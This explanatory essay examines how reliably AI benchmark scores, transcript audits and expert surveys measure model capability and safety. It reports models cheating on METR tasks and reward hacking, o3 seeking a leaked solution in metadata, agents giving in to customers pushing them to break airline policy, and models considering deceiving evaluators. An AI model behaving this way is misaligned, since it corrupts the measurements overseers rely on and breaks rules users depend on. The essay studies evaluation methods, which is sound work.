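A buyer choosing between agents may not care that every score is too high, as long as the best agent ranks first. METR's data allow a rough check of the ranking. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It made one estimate using the tests to decide what counted as success and another using the maintainers' decisions.

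| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both methods. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests, but the maintainers place it in a tie for last, which fits their complaints about its code quality. The two methods agree on the order of six of the ten pairs of models and disagree on three, and the remaining pair is tied in the maintainers' ranking. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

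Studies with newer models look more encouraging but test something slightly different. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, had experts rate 25 pieces of work by AI agents. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the automated scores (1 would mean the same order). The researchers also used the experts' feedback to improve the grading, which may have raised the agreement. The correlation compares the order of individual pieces of work, not of whole systems. One grading choice could change the ranking of systems a great deal. Claude Opus 5 came seventh overall, largely because it used the wrong file format on three tasks. Without those tasks it came second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Which rank is fairer depends on whether the user's software would also reject the files.

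*MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, compared three language models as judges. Claude Opus 5 gave higher scores than the benchmark's usual judge, GPT-5.6, but the two put the systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Yet Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of human experts on only 64.6% of individual items. We can't tell from the AI judges' agreement with each other whether its errors largely average out or the judges share a bias that experts would correct.

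Judged criteria can also affect a ranking more than fixed checks that software can run. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) graded financial models built by AI agents, using an LLM judge for some criteria and two types of fixed check for the rest. It then removed one type of criterion at a time and measured the new ranking's correlation with the original, where 1 again means the same order. Removing either type of fixed check left the correlation at 0.89 or higher, but removing the judged criteria lowered it to 0.68, so a benchmark with only the fixed checks would have ranked these agents noticeably differently.

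### The comparison that is still missing

To settle whether scores rank systems as experts do, researchers would need to run many current systems on the same tasks and have two separate panels of experts review the outputs. The experts shouldn't know which system produced an output or how it scored. They should review failures as well as passes, so that they can find where the tests were too strict. The systems should come from several developers, because GPT-5's drop in METR's results suggests that the gap between scores and expert judgement may vary between model families.

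The researchers would then compare three rankings, one from the benchmark and one from each panel. If the benchmark's ranking matches each panel's about as closely as the panels match each other, a buyer loses little by using the benchmark to choose between systems. If the panels agree with each other much more than with the benchmark, the experts are seeing something the benchmark doesn't measure. If the panels barely agree, the study is inconclusive, and the researchers would need more reviews or a clearer standard.

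Using experts to compare two systems of similar quality would be expensive. Suppose experts would accept 30% of one system's work and 35% of the other's. If they reviewed 95 independent outputs from each, the better system would come out ahead only about 77% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take roughly 470 outputs per system. At GDPval's $86 a review, that would cost about $40,000 per system for each panel of experts. A buyer who only needs to tell a strong system from a weak one could use far fewer outputs.

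A safety board has to judge one system against a threshold, so it would also need to know how far apart the two levels are, and to measure that gap again when the models change.

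## How context changes what a score means

In METR's study of code patches, a patch either passed the hidden tests or failed them, but evaluators often have to decide what counts as a pass, and that decision can greatly change a score. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs, ranging from about 11 hours to over 270.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

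A time horizon measures how many hours a person would need for a task, not how long the model can keep running. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, so METR calculated its horizon under three different rules for counting those attempts.

| How the rule treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
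| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard scoring rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the most generous rule, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

METR measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and calls the length at which it reaches 50% the model's time horizon. For a strong model, this estimate depends on very few tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. A model might pass nearly every short task, but on ten long ones pass two and fail two without cheating, and cheat on the other six. Its pass rate on the long tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success, which puts its time horizon below the length of those tasks in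 the first case and above it in the second. If the evaluator excludes the cheating, the estimate depends on four long tasks.

Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating rests on an assumption about what the cheating reveals. METR's standard rule treats a model that cheated as if it couldn't have done the task, which is too harsh if it could have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the final grade is all that matters. Leaving out attempts that involve cheating is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks make it look better than it is.

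METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. According to The Decoder, it concluded that the model was not far above the best existing ones. A scorecard might show only "11.3 hours" and leave out the other evidence that METR's experts weighed to reach that conclusion.

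The counting rule could also determine how a model is released. If a company required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the rules but not under METR's standard one. A buyer who wants agents to follow instructions has good reason to count cheating as failure, but a safety board that wants to know the most a model could do shouldn't be reassured by the lowest figure.

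### One model, two harnesses

An evaluator's choice of harness can also change a score considerably. Kirgis and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that improving the software around leading models raised their performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. In an invented example, a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 95% with one its developer designed.

The two harnesses might differ in how they manage context, the text available to a model while it works. A long run can produce more text than a model can use well, so a harness needs a method for choosing what to keep, shorten or drop.

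Both scores can be right, because each measures the model with a particular harness. A company that will run the model with the developer's own harness learns more from the 95% score. But a buyer who compares that score with a rival's on the standard harness may credit the model with an advantage that comes from the harness. A board worried about misuse should ask for results with the best harness available, since a determined attacker will look for one.

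### What a transcript can add

Nobody can recover these choices from the score alone. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts from well-known agent benchmarks and compared the problems they found with reports from METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators. They sorted the problems by which inference each one could weaken: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness, or from capability to safe deployment.

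A score can overstate capability because of cheating or understate it because of a poor test environment. Transluce, an AI research group, improved performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the benchmark's standard setup lacked.

An accurate measure of capability can still be a poor guide to usefulness. METR's maintainers would have refused about half of the patches that passed their tests. But a benchmark can also understate an agent's usefulness. In one analysis of cybersecurity tests, performance rose steadily each time the token budget (the amount of text a model can process, counted in small chunks) was multiplied by the same factor, up to 50 million tokens. An agent that runs out of budget in a test may do much better for a customer or attacker who lets it continue.

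A capable agent may be unsafe to deploy. On one task, OpenAI's o3 tried to find a solution that had leaked into the metadata, but failed. Its score doesn't reflect the attempt, but an overseer deciding how much access to give the model would want to know about it.

### Four principles for reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to first choose which inference they want to test, because this determines how much proof they need. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough. Reviewers can easily rule out false alarms by hand, so the search should miss as few cases as possible. A claim that some behaviour makes agents more likely to succeed needs more care, because both false alarms and missed cases can distort it.

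Next, evaluators should check that the transcripts contain everything needed to answer the question. A reader can't tell whether an agent broke a rule if the harness didn't record the instructions. The evaluators then write a rubric, refine it on example transcripts, and compare its labels with human labels on transcripts they didn't use to write it.

The last principle is to measure how the labels relate to the scores. In an invented example, an agent takes a shortcut in 40 of 200 runs and passes 30 of those. It passes 80 of the other 160. The risk ratio compares the two success rates:

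risk ratio = (30/40) / (80/160) = 1.5

The agent's score is 55%, but it falls to 40% if shortcuts count as failures. If only 2 of the 40 shortcut runs had passed, the score would have been 41%, and the shortcuts would hardly have inflated it. A risk ratio of 1.5 also doesn't prove that the shortcuts caused the extra passes. The agent might take shortcuts mostly on easy tasks, which it would have passed anyway.

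### The airline study, step by step

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-Bench Airline, the simulated customer-service benchmark. Its usual measure is pass^k, the chance of success in all of k attempts. If there are T tasks, and an agent succeeds in cᵢ of nᵢ runs on task i, the formula is:

pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the agent solves a task in 9 of 10 runs, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the failed run. The task therefore scores 126/252, or 0.5, at k = 5.

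| Successes in 10 runs | Pass rate | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.004 |

For nine successes in ten runs, the formula gives 0.50 rather than 0.9⁵, or 0.59. It corrects for the fact that ten runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's true success rate, and raising that estimate to the fifth power would give too high a result on average. Choosing k also requires a judgement about how much consistency the job needs. The same agent scores 90% on this task at k = 1 and 50% at k = 5.

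To find faulty tasks, two LLM judges used a rubric to assess whether the agent in a failed run had followed the airline's policy and done what the customer wanted. If a judge decided that it had, the judge looked for the benchmark fault that best explained the failure.

Some of the 25 tasks that the researchers finally rejected had simple data errors, such as a mismatched customer name. In another, the seat-upgrade tool changed only the price. More seriously, nine answer keys conflicted with the policy, often by requiring a cancellation that it didn't allow. An agent that obeyed the policy would fail these tasks, and one that broke it could pass.

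Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half. This conclusion is too strong, because their search began with tasks that almost no agent passed, and dropping hard tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. Many of the faults are probably real, since the researchers identified a specific fault in each task and the Amazon team that checked the same tasks agreed on 41 of the 50, when chance would produce agreement on about 25. But nobody repaired the tasks and reran the agents for this study, so 40.0% is the average on the 25 remaining tasks, not what the agents would have scored on a sound version of all 50.

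The researchers measured how often customers talked agents into breaking policy. They counted a case only if a clear rule forbade the request, the customer pushed for an exception, and the agent then granted it or promised to. Cancelling the wrong booking by mistake didn't count. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their pass^5 scores were similar.

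How often an agent breaks policy depends partly on how many customers push for an exception. Suppose one agent gives in to 20% of the customers who push and another to 5%. If 10% of customers push, the first agent breaks policy in 2% of conversations and the second in 0.5%. If customers learn that pushing works and half of them try it, those rates rise to 10% and 2.5%, even though the agents haven't changed and their benchmark scores would be the same.

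### Objections to log analysis

Although many of these faults are in the benchmarks, Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better ones can't replace reading transcripts, because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. SWE-bench Verified supports their argument, since three engineers checked each candidate task and still missed many faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), by Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, cites a study in which an automated auditor found 83.3% of the flaws in a scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. The improvement was inconsistent on another benchmark, for which the auditor had only summaries of the transcripts.

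These results favour doing both. Designers should repair any faulty answer key that a transcript exposes. If a transcript reveals a risk, such as a system giving in to persistent customers, they can write a test for it so that future evaluators have less to find by hand.

Others argue that only outcomes matter, so an agent that passes a test by an unexpected shortcut has still passed. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use. This is convincing when the shortcut works only on the test. For example, an agent that finds the test's answers online can't do the same with a customer's new problem. The argument is less convincing when the shortcut would also work on the job and nobody would object to it, because an agent that finds a quicker legitimate way to the right result should pass.

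A deleted branch of code or a wrong charge to a customer is an outcome even if the grader didn't record it, so the objection also defines "outcome" too narrowly. Log analysis often just counts results that the score left out. But when a model considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly, the result is the same as if it had never considered it. Such reasoning matters only if it predicts harmful behaviour elsewhere, and an evaluator needs evidence that it does.

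The LLM judges that read transcripts also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps. But in their airline study, the judges raised many false alarms, though they missed few faults. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 70% of the benchmark. The judges worked well as a first filter, but people had to check what they flagged.

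Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that search transcripts for leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats, and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. They also missed some faults, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks, types of fault and models. The people who checked the results could see the scanners' output, so their labels weren't fully independent.

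Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an evaluator would have to read. If 5% of transcripts contain a fault, and a reader catches a share s of the faults, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is:

(1 − 0.05s)ⁿ

Assume that a fault appears in 5% of transcripts, and that a person catches it 80% of the time and a scanner 50%. The chance of missing it entirely then falls to about 5% after 75 transcripts for the person and 120 for the scanner. A less accurate reader can compensate by reading more, which is easy for software. But this works only if the misses are random. A scanner that can't recognise a certain kind of fault will keep missing it, however many transcripts it reads.

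### When the auditor's context changes the result

Scanners read existing runs. Automated auditors also create runs, by inventing situations that might lead a model to misbehave. In Petri, an auditing tool, an auditor model plays the user and the environment for a target model, and a third model scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on what the auditor has to read. They used four pairs of auditor and target models in coding scenarios, with 20 audits for most combinations. The audits tested for reward hacking (using an unintended workaround to complete a task), compliance with harmful instructions, and sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user).

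Some auditors received a real software project as inspiration. Average reward-hacking scores then fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two pairs that had shown more than minimal reward hacking. Other auditors received transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, and reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither resource consistently affected scores for the other two behaviours.

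The transcripts may not have mattered much. Auditors who got only the abstract of the related benchmark's paper produced most of the same increase in scores, probably because the abstract gave them ideas for tempting a model to cheat. When the researchers framed reward hacking differently, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but the real software still lowered them in three of the four pairs.

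It isn't clear which score a safety board should believe. The real project may have made the audits more realistic, so they showed more accurately how the target behaves at work. Or it may have limited the auditor to one kind of scenario and kept it from finding worse ones. In the two pairs where reward hacking fell, the judges also rated the audits as more realistic, which fits either explanation.

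The board first has to decide what it wants to know. If it wants to find the worst a model might do, the auditor should have any material that helps the search, so a higher score may mean a better search. If it wants to estimate how often a behaviour will occur, the auditor needs scenarios that resemble actual use, and a score of 6.1 from scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour doesn't provide that estimate. In either case, the choice of auditor, its instructions and its materials could change the result severalfold, so a scorecard that names only the target model is incomplete.

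### Safety tests that stop after one message

In many safety tests, the evaluator sends a single prompt and grades the reply instead of holding a conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how likely and severe the harm would be.

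*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed reduced safety to a pass or fail and ignored severity. It also criticises evaluators for treating refusal rates as if they measured harm in the real world. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that rewards refusals, but it would not help a person who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

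Single-prompt tests can also miss harm that builds up gradually. Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question might seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

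Even without escalation, this rule produces much higher failure rates than a single-prompt test. If each reply has an independent chance q of being inappropriate, the chance that a conversation with n replies fails is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over five replies and 33% over twenty. When real users escalate their requests, later replies become riskier than earlier ones, so evaluators have to run whole conversations because they can't calculate the failure rate from first messages alone.

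Anthropic bases its recommendations on its own experience, and it sells AI models, so it benefits if overseers stop rewarding needless refusals, which annoy customers. Anyone with access to a model can check the argument about escalation without trusting Anthropic, by trying the same request over one message and over ten. Comparing companies is harder, because two of them could report very different failure rates for equally safe models if one simulated longer conversations or told its simulated user to push harder. A buyer would need to see those settings before treating the lower rate as a sign of a safer model.

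## How reliable is expert judgement when the benchmarks run out?

A benchmark can put an upper limit on an overseer's estimate of a system's ability only while the system still fails some of the tasks. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them or shows the limits of their ability. Overseers then have to rely more on the judgement of people who know the system, and those people make errors too.

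### How benchmarks run out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks that developers or researchers use widely, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

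S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. An S close to 1 means the benchmark can't distinguish between the top models, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues based the standard error on the square root of the number of test questions, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top models score between 90% and 92% on 400 questions. The formula treats the test as if it had only 20 questions and gives an S of 0.95 (very high). With all 400 questions, S would be 0.38 (moderate). When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% remained in the same category. The order is therefore more reliable than the headline count of 29.

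The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the top five models scored between 30% and 32% on the same test, S would be 0.98, even though the test is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. A new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. The saturated share rose from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five years old. This age trend could be due to chance, but age and size were also the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the features together. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Benchmarks written by experts lasted better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

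Saturation makes it harder for a buyer to choose between the best products. It also affects safety boards, which often use benchmarks to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model can't do tasks that take an expert eight hours, it can't do the expert's whole job. But a model that passes those tasks may still be unable to do the job, which also involves deciding what is worth doing and working for weeks without clear instructions. The board therefore can't tell from a pass whether the model has the dangerous ability.

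### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 staff

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress so much that its safety checks can't keep up. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and show how it had reduced them.

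According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold. In one test, it had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 sped the code up 427-fold with an experimental harness and 190-fold with the standard one.

Opus 4.6 fell just short of an easier threshold. It solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and needed more than 22.5. But OpenAI audited that benchmark and found many tests that rejected correct work, so faulty tests may explain the shortfall.

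Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness.

| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

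Some of the five who gave the higher answers had also made comments that seemed to contradict those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card then gave the result as 0 out of 16.

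The staff also said that the model had trouble managing a week of ambiguous work, revising its plans when it learned something new, and keeping track of a large codebase, and that it lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. An overseer can learn from these comments what to watch for in the next model, but not from the saturated tests or the 0 out of 16 result. The estimates of how much the model raised productivity were less helpful, since they ranged from 30% to 700%.

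Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said it was in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. In an update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called such assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose to publish a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which a model over the threshold would have required. That made the decision depend less on whether the 16 people were right.

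### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic used the same survey in a risk report that month. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

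METR was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also gave some weight to information that Anthropic shared privately. The public use can't have informed the release decision, because it came afterwards.

One of METR's main criticisms was that the lowest answer available on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. A board should act on a chance far below 50% when a wrong release would do much more harm than needless caution, but it can't tell from this answer whether the chance is high enough to warrant action.

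METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the high-risk answers can only reduce their number. If any of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had misread the question, the follow-up would have missed it.

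The follow-up was also less conclusive than the 0 out of 16 suggests. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. In its published review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the risk report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in its title and opening statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor faults.

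METR considered two gaps in the wider argument more serious. The first was that an AI system could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI and expert performance in each field.

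METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and reporting what access each person had to the model and for how long. Anthropic could also track other signs of acceleration, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient. The survey changes would give a better picture of what staff believe, but METR doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

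### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most of those who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

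Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%.

These people knew their projects extremely well and had just done the work. Their error is a serious problem for surveys that ask staff how much a model can do, because those staff rely on the same kind of experience. Specialists who only read about the experiment did no better. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

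The slowdown has probably ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger METR study that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first study now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both results could be due to chance. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, which probably removed much of the work on which AI helped most.

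The follow-up therefore changes the answer about AI tools, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed. It also shows that running a trial instead of asking experts gets harder as the technology improves, because a trial needs people who will work without it, and fewer are willing to.

If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake as the developers, they overestimated the model, and the company's conclusion that the model was below the threshold is more likely to be right than it appears. Other evidence suggests that they underestimated it.

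### Experts who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) about threats to humanity and the progress of AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports how the predictions that had come due turned out. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

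One surprise can't show that a forecast of 8.6% was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about one time in twelve. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. But those misses are related, because one unexpected advance in AI can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

The institute also found that experts misjudged what AI could already do. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but testing by SecureBio, a research organisation, indicated that an existing model had already done it.

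Anthropic's survey asked staff to judge both how well the model worked now and how capable three months of better software would make it. Developers in METR's trial were too optimistic on the first kind of question, while forecasters have often been too cautious on the second, so a board can't correct for both errors by adjusting every answer in one direction. It needs to know how accurate these particular people are on questions like these.

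### Better ways to ask experts

The easiest improvement is to have experts give their estimates before they hear anyone else's. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out a full procedure. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names. The group discusses the reasons for the differences and any evidence that some members lacked. Each expert then privately revises their estimate, and the facilitator averages the results.

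If Anthropic had used this procedure, the five staff who gave higher answers could have explained them to the other 11, and all 16 could then have revised their answers. The discussion would also have exposed different readings of the question before anyone gave a final answer.

Private answers don't remove errors that everyone shares. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is:

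σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are uncorrelated, the average of 16 estimates has one-sixteenth of a single person's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has 53% of that variance, which makes it less accurate than the average of two independent estimates. Surveying 100 people would hardly help. Colleagues at one company use the same model with the same tools, and may all hope that it is safe to release, so their errors are probably correlated. Surveying more people, as METR advises, would therefore help less than collecting other kinds of evidence, which it also advises.

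A harder but more informative step is to ask calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), uses them to decide how much weight to give each expert. For every question, an expert gives three values, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the four resulting bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

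To measure how far an expert is from this pattern over N questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers in band i and pᵢ the expected share:

D = 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance (calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can avoid being wrong by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

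In an invented example, three engineers estimate how long 20 programming tasks will take with AI, and the company then times the tasks. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Engineer | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.974 | 1 | 82% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 2 | 18% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and sounds the most certain, but half of the true answers fall outside those ranges, when only 10% should. A simple average of the three experts' estimates would give C a third of the weight.

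Weighting experts by accuracy doesn't always beat a simple average. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies. Accuracy-based weights did better in all but one study when tested on the questions used to set them. On held-out questions, they gave much narrower ranges than equal weights but were less well calibrated. A company with only a few calibration questions might do better to drop the worst forecasters and average the rest.

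It also has to find questions that resemble the one it cares about. Estimating how long a task takes with AI is closer to Anthropic's question than general knowledge is, but still very different from predicting when a model could replace a colleague. Because the method averages existing opinions, it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Giving all the weight to the experts in the 2022 tournament, and none to the superforecasters, would have raised the forecast for the mathematics gold medal to only 8.6%.

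Calibration questions would at least give staff the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Anthropic's own question could also provide feedback, since it had a three-month deadline. During those three months, the company could have given Opus 4.6 better tooling, assigned it a sample of entry-level work and compared the results with the 16 answers.

Outside reviewers are useful because they are less likely to make the same errors as a company's own staff. METR hadn't built the model, and it brought its own test results and its experience of how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. But it wasn't fully independent, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR disclosed the veto and wants to drop it in future. Still, a reader who sees only published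 reviews can't know whether a company has blocked others.

### Who decides and who can object

Three sets of rules show how much weight developers and regulators now give to tests and to judgement. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after announcing that Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

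Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, acknowledges that the company can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for strong arguments, published in a risk report every three to six months. The new threshold for automated research is much higher than the one applied to Opus 4.6. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

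The second condition relies on a measured trend. If training compute and algorithms together normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Outsiders can check growth against that figure, but whether automation caused the change remains a judgement. Measuring progress in capabilities also requires benchmarks that aren't saturated.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the categories of risk that the company tracks most closely to be measurable by evaluations, but it describes the thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. No score defines that level, though evaluations indicate when a model may have reached it.

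The EU Code requires companies to run state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include benchmarks, attempts by experts to make the model misbehave, and trials of how much the model helps people do something dangerous. Companies must also define measurable levels of risk in advance and explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate governance framework how its practices meet the Code and a similar California law.

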